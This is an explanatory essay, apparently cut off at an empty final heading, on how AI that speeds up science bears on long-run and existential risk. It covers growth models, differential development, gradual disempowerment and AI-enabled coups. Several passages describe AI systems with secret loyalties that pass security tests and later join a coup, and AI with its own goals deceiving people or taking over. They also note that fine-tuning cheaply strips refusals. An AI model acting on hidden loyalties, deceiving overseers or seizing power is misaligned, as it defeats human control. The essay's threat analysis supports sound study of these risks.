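# AI that advances science: its speed, its direction and long-run safety

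## What science-advancing AI is, and how its speed differs from its direction

Science-advancing AI is any AI system whose work produces new scientific or technical knowledge. Some of these systems do a single task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, while others plan experiments, run them and interpret the results. The usual argument for them is that they speed up science. In *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that the scientific workforce of the United States has grown more than sevenfold in half a century while the social progress one would expect from it has slowed, and they argue that AI can help to restore the pace. Other researchers study how the same systems affect humanity's long-run future, and for that question it matters a good deal which science speeds up.

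In June 2026 a Cambridge team published the first human trial of a vaccine whose active component was designed by AI. According to The Conversation's *World’s first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026), the team used AI to scan sarbecoviruses, the family that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19, for features that evolution has left largely unchanged. A vaccine aimed at those features might protect against the whole family, including bat viruses that have yet to infect anyone. Nearly 40 people took part in the trial, and Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026) quotes the study's finding that the data do "not support a robust vaccine-induced increase in antibody responses" beyond the levels participants already had. The University of Cambridge has presented the trial as proof that the design method is safe. No serious side effects appeared, but the trial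 was too small to establish much more than that.

AI can also help design better AI. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very capable AI, reports that by March 2025 AI companies were increasingly using AI systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Designing better AI and designing a universal vaccine both advance science, but they may push long-run risk in opposite directions. A working universal vaccine would close off one route to catastrophe. Better AI helps with almost every kind of research, so it could speed up the design of both vaccines and pathogens. It could hasten the arrival of systems that people cannot control, but it could also do much of the research that would make such systems safe.

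### Four kinds of system

The vaccine algorithm is a narrow scientific model, which developers train for one kind of scientific task. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the best-known example, and the related model AlphaMissense shows how such a model fits into laboratory work. The average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants, which are single-letter changes in DNA. Most are harmless, but some contribute to diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and an experiment to test them often covers just one protein. AlphaMissense classified 89% of the 71 million possible human variants as either likely benign (57%) or likely harmful (32%), which, as Griffin and colleagues explain, lets scientists focus their experiments on the variants most likely to cause disease. The model only classifies variants, so a person still chooses the question and decides what to do with the answer.

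A research agent is a general AI model with tools and memory, so that it can carry out many steps of a research project. One example is Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and several language-model agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses, then revise the best. In November 2024, Griffin and colleagues judged that assistants built on language models made a relatively small contribution to a narrow range of tasks, such as literature reviews. In their own demonstration, a model extracted specific data from the relevant part of 200,000 papers within a day. Research agents have developed quickly since then, so the 2024 judgement is not a reliable description of 2026.

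AI connected to a robotic laboratory can also handle the physical side of an experiment. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to search tools, a code interpreter and liquid-handling robots. Given a short written request, the system worked out a procedure for a standard type of reaction in organic chemistry, and the robots ran it. But Griffin and colleagues expect automation to be harder where an experiment needs complicated handling in a wet laboratory, human participants or a long wait to see how a disease progresses. The vaccine's trial, for example, began in late 2021, and the results came out in June 2026. An algorithm that designed the antigen in an afternoon would have changed that schedule very little. The trial was a bottleneck, a step that stays slow while others speed up and so limits the whole process.

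In automated AI research, AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. The coding and data generation that Forethought described in 2025 are a partial form of it. In the full form, AI would handle the entire cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. This work differs from other scientific uses of AI because a better AI researcher can help build its successor, which a better protein model does not do. Most of the experiments also run on computers, so researchers do not have to grow cells or follow patients. The resulting systems later serve as research agents and laboratory controllers. One general model may do chemistry for one customer and AI research for another, so these categories distinguish uses of AI more reliably than they distinguish the systems themselves.

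### Existential risk and the long view

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) arrived at the idea by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. Existential risks threaten everyone, and the damage is terminal. A conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style tyranny would not qualify, because humanity could recover from either, but permanent stagnation would count even if nobody died. Bostrom also counts a failure to develop technological civilisation as an existential disaster, so permanently halting science would not avoid existential disaster under his definition.

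In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom's definition sets the bar too high and treats violence on a planetary scale as a lesser class of disaster. Bostrom had already written that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. This answers only part of the objection, because he also proposes a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which tells people to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offers the rule as a guide that leaves room for other moral aims, but anyone who followed it strictly would give weight to mass suffering only so far as it affected humanity's permanent prospects.

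The reason to judge a policy over centuries is that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Suppose faster research brings a set of cures forward by ten years, and people would otherwise have enjoyed those cures for a thousand years. The speed-up adds ten years of benefit, or 1%. If it also raised the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point, the expected loss would exceed the gain, even counting only the cures. Over ten thousand years, the break-even point falls to a tenth of a percentage point. The same calculation counts just as strongly in favour of a speed-up that lowers the risk.

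That arithmetic gives a year of benefit in the distant future the same weight as a year of benefit now, and it assumes that someone can estimate the effect on risk. A person who cares mainly about people now alive, some of whom will die waiting for the cures, will get a different answer. Bostrom adds that societies learned to handle epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, which cannot work for an existential disaster because nobody would be left to learn from it.

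### Speed, order and kind

A policy on science-advancing AI can change the speed of all science, the order in which results arrive, or the kind of AI that produces them.

A hypothetical example shows how speeding up all of science differs from changing the order in which discoveries arrive. Suppose a method for making a new pathogen will arrive in ten years and a working defence in fourteen. The exposure window, the time between a dangerous capability's arrival and the deployment of a working countermeasure, is four years. If all science goes twice as fast, the dates become year five and year seven. The window shrinks to two years, but governments have half as long to prepare. The window may also shrink by less than this, since trials and factories may not speed up as much as research. If instead only the defence arrives five years sooner, in year nine, there is no window. When the two dates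 are close, a small shift can be enough to close the window, which is why Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats even a brief speed-up of the right application as worth having.

The order in which technologies arrive is harder to control than a timetable suggests, because much research is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unprotected animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Someone planning the order of technologies in advance would not have classed mouse contraception as weapons research. The work soon appeared in the open literature.

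The kind of AI used is a separate choice from the order of results. Two laboratories might produce the same vaccine in the same year, one with a narrow model and the other with a general agent, and leave the world with very different AI systems. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) use "differential application development" to mean speeding up beneficial uses of AI, which changes the order of results. They use "differential paradigm development" to mean helping safer approaches to building AI succeed, which changes the kind of AI. They would, for instance, favour agents that developers assemble from a language model and surrounding software over agents trained end to end, because people can see more of what the assembled agents are doing. They also suspect that training a system by rewarding its behaviour is more likely to introduce subversive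 goals than using methods that put no direct pressure on its high-level planning.

Steering the paradigm may be hard. Which approach wins may be partly inevitable, and competing with the companies behind the dominant approaches could be very expensive. Backing a whole approach may also speed up AI in general more than backing one application would. The two strategies can overlap, since an application of one generation of AI can become the foundation of the next.

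### From 2002 to the present

In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies are developed, which he called differential technological development. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least where many states act independently and the work needs no rare materials or large plants. But they could influence the rate of development and perhaps its sequence, and he argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

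His candidates for speeding up included superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human level. He wrote that it had its own dangers, but that humanity would have to face those at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence would shorten the time between the first self-replicating nanotechnology weapons and adequate defences. On this reasoning, AI that designs better AI belonged with vaccines among the technologies to speed up.

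Two decades later the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspected that few people still saw it that way. He objected that superintelligence would make the nanotechnology problem worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He also wondered whether people call a technology protective just because it works against the danger they are currently discussing, which was nanotechnology around 2002 and AI by 2024. A missile shield looks defensive, yet it may make its owner more willing to strike first. Nielsen finds the distinction reasonably clear for existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but it gets murky for the long-run effects of new ones, which the concept is meant to address. This is a serious weakness, especially for general-purpose tools. The distinction still works fairly well for smoke detectors and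 pathogen sensors.

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to intellectual progress in *Intelligence Explosion*. They wanted work on the scientific and philosophical problems of AI safety to outpace work on AI capability. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI able to do all the human work involved in advancing science could transform the world even if it fell short of general intelligence.

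The proposals of 2025 kept only the half of the original idea that involved speeding technologies up. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would speed up chosen AI applications and leave the rest alone, a strategy known as differential acceleration. They argue that slowing a technology puts its opponents in conflict with everyone who wants it, and that other investors may step in where one withdraws. Nielsen is less ready to give up on restraint, observing that people benefit from locks even though locks do not stop a determined burglar.

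### Five positions

People who accept that the long-run future matters still disagree about what to do with science-advancing AI. Some, including Karnofsky, think automated science matters most because so many later technologies would come from it. Others think different developments in AI will matter more, such as its use to concentrate power or help rivals reach agreements. A third group wants all science to go faster and thinks delay itself harms health, prosperity and safety. Forethought would prioritize protective science, meaning research that mainly helps prevent, detect or withstand catastrophic harm, including AI safety research. A final group wants AI research to slow, especially research done by AI systems, so that safety work has time to catch up.

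## The case that automated science matters most

This case starts with a shortage of researchers. New ideas come from people, and the number of people who can do research grows slowly, which limits how fast technologies that depend on new ideas can advance. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI could do all the human work involved in advancing science and technology. He calls such an AI PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), and it could be one system or a collection of them.

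Computers already contribute to innovation, but they cannot do every step, so the supply of people still limits its pace. PASTA would remove that limit. A scientist takes decades to raise and train, whereas a PASTA system could make copies of itself, including temporary ones, and run them at different speeds. Some copies would work on making computers cheaper and AI better, which would make it possible to run more copies and produce more ideas. Karnofsky thinks the systems would only need to match people at finding better and cheaper ways to make more of themselves, not become far more intelligent than people.

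The last step in the argument links fast science to the long-run future. An explosion in research could quickly lead to technologies that would otherwise be far off, such as digital people (computer simulations of human minds) and bioweapons or robot armies capable of wiping out humanity. People might use these weapons for their own purposes, or AI systems with their own goals might trick people into using them. If such technologies will determine how the long-run future goes, and all of them come from research, then whatever automates research largely determines when they arrive. That is a strong reason to watch it closely, but a weaker reason to rank it above everything else, because the date a technology arrives doesn't determine who controls it or what they do with it.

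### Why general AI may not be necessary

Karnofsky introduced PASTA partly to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. AI would only have to be able to do research to have the effects he describes.

To illustrate how it could be built, he imagines an AI playing a game whose moves include downloading papers, designing experiments and planning manufacturing processes, while human judges score how much each move advances science. He calls this wildly impractical and expects development to be more piecemeal. Some systems would learn to write papers, others to criticise blueprints or check for errors, and manager systems would assign the work. Each might begin as a separate commercial product. Eventually, a set of them would together be able to do everything in science that used to require a person.

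It is unclear how much narrower than general AI PASTA would be. The same essay suggests that the systems might learn science from textbooks and brainstorm about breakthroughs much as people do. A collection of systems that could do that, and also choose research questions and manage other workers, would have most of what people mean by general intelligence. "Narrower" seems to mean that PASTA need not do the rest of human work, such as teaching children or running a restaurant, not that it would resemble AlphaFold.

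### How research effort turns into growth

Economists describe the link between research and technological progress with a short equation. Let A stand for the level of technology and R for research effort:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^φ

The left side is the amount that technology improves in a year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, and a negative φ means that they make new ones harder, perhaps because researchers find the easy ideas first.

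Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, c × R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, unless R rises too. Growth stays steady only when the two effects cancel, which happens when

growth of A = λ × (growth of R) / (1 − φ)

The quantity 1 − φ therefore measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) call it β and estimate it for the United States. They measured research effort as spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year, but the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) did not rise with it. By the end of the period, each unit of research effort produced about one forty-first as much growth as at the start.

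Their working paper puts β at 3.4 for the whole economy, with λ equal to 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the team's estimate as 3.1. With β at 3.1, research effort that grows 4% a year produces technological growth of about 1.3% a year, close to the historical record. If research effort grew 25% a year, technology would grow about 8% a year and double in about nine years instead of more than fifty. With β at 3.4, that 8% would be a little over 7%.

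So far, R grows for reasons outside the equation, such as larger research budgets. PASTA would add a feedback loop, because better technology would increase research effort. If R is proportional to A^σ, where σ (sigma) measures the strength of that effect, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(λσ + φ). Growth accelerates only if λσ + φ is greater than 1. With λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 3.1, σ has to exceed 3.1 for growth to accelerate.

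That condition is demanding because research effort would have to increase more than 8.6-fold every time technology doubled. If research effort only doubled, progress would continue, but each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the one before. If σ were 4.1, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and growth would keep accelerating until it reached some physical limit.

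The condition is much easier to meet in some fields than in others. The table uses estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues. Its last column, calculated from the equation with λ = 1, gives the increase in research effort needed to keep growth steady each time the technology doubles. Growth accelerates only if the feedback loop increases research effort by more than that.

| What improves | Period | β | Research effort needed per doubling |
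|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Sales of listed US companies | three decades | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

Chips are the important case for PASTA. Doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but this is mainly because the industry has doubled density so many times. Each doubling makes the next only slightly harder. Denser chips would also let companies run more AI researchers, so a loop between chips and AI could plausibly pass a test that the economy as a whole would fail. An argument for explosive progress is therefore more convincing for the technologies that make AI than for technology in general. However, the chip estimate comes from decades when companies could build factories as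 fast as new designs required them, and construction might not keep up with an AI-driven speed-up. Whether research on AI software has similarly good returns is a separate empirical question.

Economists also dispute whether ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents an analysis of US Census Bureau data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, which found that the returns to research spending rose sharply. On this account, overall productivity has stagnated because rivals make ideas obsolete sooner, not because ideas have become harder to find. If so, β may be lower than 3.1 and a feedback loop easier to sustain. But large numbers of AI researchers working for competing companies might also make each other's results obsolete faster, so the finding does not clearly favour an explosion.

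### A century in a decade

Even a temporary acceleration in progress could overwhelm the institutions that deal with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They set λ, the exponent on research effort, at three-quarters, so a hundredfold rise in effort speeds research up only about thirtyfold. Reaching ten times the present pace would take an immediate 21.5-fold rise in effort. They set β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4, so effort would then have to grow 40% a year to hold that pace. Including the initial jump, effort would rise about 600-fold over the decade, equivalent to roughly one doubling a year.

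They expect AI to supply far more than that. When they wrote, in March 2025, companies were cutting the computation needed to run a model of given ability about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Their cautious scenario assumes much less. Companies can no longer scale up training, AI does not accelerate its own improvement, and research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches the whole human research workforce. That still comes to a ten-million-fold increase over ten years, which the equation converts into more than three hundred years of progress at today's rate. (A later passage gives the cautious increase as ten billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years yields the smaller number.)

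Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse need only a 10,000-fold increase in research effort. Their cautious scenario has a ten million-fold increase, a thousand times what they need, so errors of detail hardly matter. The larger doubt is whether the equation still holds so far outside the data behind it. Research effort rose 23-fold in the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, and nobody has observed the effects of a ten million-fold rise. The calculation also starts from the day AI matches human research labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades but not certain.

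"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why the pace matters by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

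A tenfold acceleration in technology would do more than make the same history happen faster, because people would not think or learn ten times as fast, and parliaments and regulators would keep many of their old schedules. In the United States, a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such an acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

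Many decisions would arise in such a decade, including some that later generations could not easily reverse. They concern what the paper calls grand challenges, which are developments whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, a lower bar than existential risk. Examples include new weapons, AI that escapes human control, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. The paper calculates that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A government could therefore build such an arsenal quickly and in secret. Well-behaved AI advisers might help with some of these decisions, but others would come up before such advisers existed.

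MacAskill and Moorhouse's case supports preparing for automated science, whatever one thinks its ideal speed is. It doesn't imply that a fast decade would be worse than a slow century, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing this.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar forecast for biology and medicine. He predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields into 5 to 10, a prospect he calls the "compressed 21st century", in a passage of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024). According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he means preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. One of his reasons is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the great discoveries in biology, often the same people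 repeatedly. He takes this as a sign that skill matters more than luck, and AI could supply much more skill. He is very sceptical, though, that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year.

In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" appearing around 2027, with 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He writes that AI this powerful could be one or two years away or considerably further off. There are about ten million human researchers today, so adding 50 million of ordinary ability would raise research effort sixfold. With λ at three-quarters, the pace of science would rise less than fourfold. A tenfold speed-up would require newcomers who were much better or much faster than today's researchers.

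That speed-up is also hard to achieve in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse list drug development among the fields where slow experiments would hold back progress. Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade relies partly on mathematics, computer science and simulation instead, so it could hold even if Amodei's forecast for biology fails.

### Dangerous knowledge and obedient AI

Fast discovery could be dangerous even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly benefits people, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, civilisation will eventually acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default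 condition". Part of that condition, as the summary *civilizational vulnerabilities* explains, is that states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A black ball therefore need not be an existential disaster in his earlier sense.

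Nielsen applied the hypothesis to AI in 2025, asking whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap, easy-to-make technology that could kill more than 90% of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but mirror bacteria are a possible candidate. These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Several scientists who had been working towards creating them have publicly stopped.

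Nielsen argues that AI able to understand nature deeply will uncover dangerous facts along with useful ones. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and semiconductors and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He does not think people could have had the benefits without the danger. AI companies can train their systems to refuse harmful requests, but armies and open-source developers will set different limits, and refusals are easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

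An AI that obeys its user is only as safe as the user. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, some with scientific expertise, and tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people and injured or sickened thousands, but its attacks had limited success. Capable AI could give such groups the competence they have lacked. Nielsen accepts that his worry is about scientific ingenuity used for destruction, whether it comes from people or machines. He suspects that much work on aligning AI with the goals people intend does more harm than good, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell and so brings the dangerous knowledge closer.

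One reply is that developers could align AI to a principle instead of to its user. Such a system might decline to develop any technology that human institutions could not cope with. This is plausible because people have sometimes foreseen dangers early, as when physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission. But the principle would protect people only if every developer of sufficiently capable AI adopted it, and Nielsen's point about removable safeguards suggests that some would not.

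A stronger objection to the claim that science matters most is that some catastrophic risks from AI do not depend on scientific discovery. AI systems that ran much of the world's infrastructure could cut people off from food and power without inventing anything. The evidence for the claim is also thin. Nielsen compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models.

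### If AI can do only 99% of the work

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky describes the objection he considers most serious, which is his own. AI might be able to do 99% of what scientific progress requires, but not the rest. For example, it might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get regulatory approval. The remaining 1% could then become a bottleneck, and growth might fall far short of an explosion. Even if AI could do everything, it might still have to wait for experiments to finish. Karnofsky adds that expert surveys about when AI will match people at every task may not settle the matter, since some experts may have had a slightly weaker kind of AI in mind.

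How much the last 1% of research left to people slows it down depends on whether that is 1% of the time or 1% of the tasks. If people's work takes 1% of a project's time and AI makes the rest instantaneous, research can go up to a hundred times faster. If it is 1% of the tasks but takes half the time, as a clinical trial easily could, research can go at most twice as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse deal with this partly by treating thinking and physical work as substitutes, so that enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of equipment. They give thinking a weight of 70% in producing research, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. With no growth in laboratories or equipment, the amount of thinking then has to rise only about 3.7 times further to reach a tenfold pace. They defend treating the two as substitutes by pointing out that AI researchers could spend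 the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

A footnote in the same paper tests a harsher assumption, that extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel. Even if ideas don't get harder to find, a ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that would count as a tenfold speed-up. The paper acknowledges that its case "no longer seems clear" under this assumption, especially if ideas do get harder to find. Whether a century of progress fits into a decade thus depends more on how much research has to happen in sequence than on how many AI researchers there are.

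Karnofsky largely accepts the objection, but replies that only a small set of activities would need to be fully automated. If AI could develop and build ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and probes that put more computers in space, then energy, materials and computing power could all grow explosively, even if medicine and most of the economy stayed slow. He admits that he has not shown this in a way that would convince a sceptic, and that his confidence comes partly from conversations and from his sense of how well informed the different sides are.

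The reply reduces the number of bottlenecks, but all four of his examples involve building physical things. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast that could go. High-tech factories and power plants take one to three years to build, and the quickest example they cite, Tesla's factory in Shanghai, took ten months. If automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them worked on making more factories, their number would double about every two and a half years, or grow roughly sixteenfold in a decade. The estimate leaves out permit delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect military and economic pressure to override permit requirements, since a country that waived them could soon hold most of the world's industry. But other governments would have years to notice and respond.

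## The case that other AI developments matter more

Karnofsky's feedback loop runs through mines, factories and power plants, where most of the work is not research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will raise growth mainly by automating ordinary, non-research work. They also argue that this broad automation will speed up technological progress more than automated research will.

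### How much growth comes from research

Their main evidence is that research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research with about 0.2 percentage points a year of growth in total factor productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) attribute a quarter of total factor productivity growth to publicly funded research, which adds another 0.2 points. Together, these account for 0.4 points of the 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. Roughly half of that 1.9% came from capital deepening (more equipment per worker), and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

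This accounting probably understates how much research contributes. Firms often buy new machines because research has made them worth buying, yet the accounts attribute the gain to capital.

If labour in the US economy rises by 1%, output rises by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of a 1% rise in research. Even if all productivity growth came from research, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% rise in research would raise output by only about 0.3%. On that assumption, doubling research would eventually raise output by about 23%, while doubling labour would raise it by about 52%.

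These equal percentages represent very different amounts, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Doubling research labour would cost a twentieth as much as doubling all labour, and on Erdil and Barnett's own estimate it would bring something like a fifth of the gain. So while AI workers were scarce, each would add more to the economy as a researcher than in an ordinary job. The argument for ordinary work is stronger once AI workers are plentiful. It is also stronger if companies follow profit, because a firm that pays for research captures little of the benefit.

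### Which jobs AI could do first

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, only one could. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and the results were similar. An AI that could do everything on those lists could also do most other work.

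AI research needs no tissue samples, so the argument there rests on a different obstacle, the supply of computing power. Researchers need ideas and also computing power to test them, and more of one may not make up for a shortage of the other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other. The figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research had the same value and the two inputs started with equal weight, unlimited research labour on a fixed stock of computers would produce only about five times as much research.

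MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation in effect uses a value of 1, which imposes no such ceiling. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research itself, so the expectation that a software feedback loop would die out is based largely on an analogy with factories.

Company incentives could also reverse the order. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that for a year or two, publicly available models will do much worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best engineers will be working on skills that speed up that research. AI would then get good at AI research before teaching or fiction writing, even if it got good at medical research much later.

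### Economic value and long-run importance

In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that past data understate what automated research could do, because human limits, such as the few hours of hard thinking a scientist can manage in a day, have always held research back. Another asked Barnett whether he would value curing all disease and solving energy more than any rise in output.

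Barnett replied that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating other labour, because technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labour of people outside research, which bring inventions from the laboratory into use. He said he was not ranking technological progress below other goods.

This is a fair answer about cures, since a drug needs factories and hospitals before it helps anyone. It leaves the long-run question open, because output is a poor measure of what changes humanity's prospects. The Manhattan Project cost well under 1% of American output during the war, and a vaccine that stopped a pandemic from starting would barely show up in growth figures. A government with a limited supply of AI workers might also gain more power by assigning them to weapons, chips and AI than by raising consumption. Erdil and Barnett give good reasons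 to expect disruption across the labour market, but showing that it could do permanent damage would take a separate argument.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to run them. Voting and consumer choice also help. Nobody has seen how these institutions behave when they don't depend on human work.

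About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which steers production. If AI did the same work more cheaply, most of that income would go elsewhere, along with the influence it gives people over what firms produce.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also ran its police and army with AI, it would no longer have to worry that its forces might refuse an order.

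Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This has been a crude safeguard for culture, but AI systems that write, recommend content and talk to one another could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

No AI has to seek power for any of this to happen. A firm that insists on having humans make its decisions loses business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. The early signs may even be encouraging. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over tasks and then collapse before automation is complete.

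Some remedies would only shift the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but lose their say in how society is run. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, which could lead to human extinction.

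People might also hope to keep control by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth does not guarantee influence when technology changes quickly. But the aristocrats lost to other people, who still needed workers and customers, so the example provides little evidence of how far a decline could go.

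This process could happen without any speed-up in science. It needs only AI that is cheap and good enough across most kinds of work, not a single transformative advance. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Human researchers could make that progress at their usual pace. Slower progress would give legislators more time, though it would not remove the pressure to replace people. An AI able to do nearly all cognitive work could presumably do scientific work too, so science would stay slow in such a world only if something else, such as clinical trials, held it back.

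### Seizing power with few helpers

A small group could also take power on purpose. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody could resist.

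The long-run danger is that such a regime might be unusually hard to remove. Dictators have fallen when their armies changed sides, but an army of machines loyal to the regime would not change sides.

Using loyal or secretly loyal systems doesn't depend on faster science. It requires machines that can do the jobs of soldiers and officials, and governments that buy them. Sole access, by contrast, gives a decisive advantage only if one group's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Automated AI research could open that gap quickly, and AI-designed weapons could widen it. Even if AI never sped up science, there would still be a risk of a coup, but it would probably come more from governments and armies than from a laboratory that had pulled ahead.

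A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt could also lead to a takeover by AI. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This would give a system with goals of its own an easy opportunity to take over.

### If adoption sets the pace

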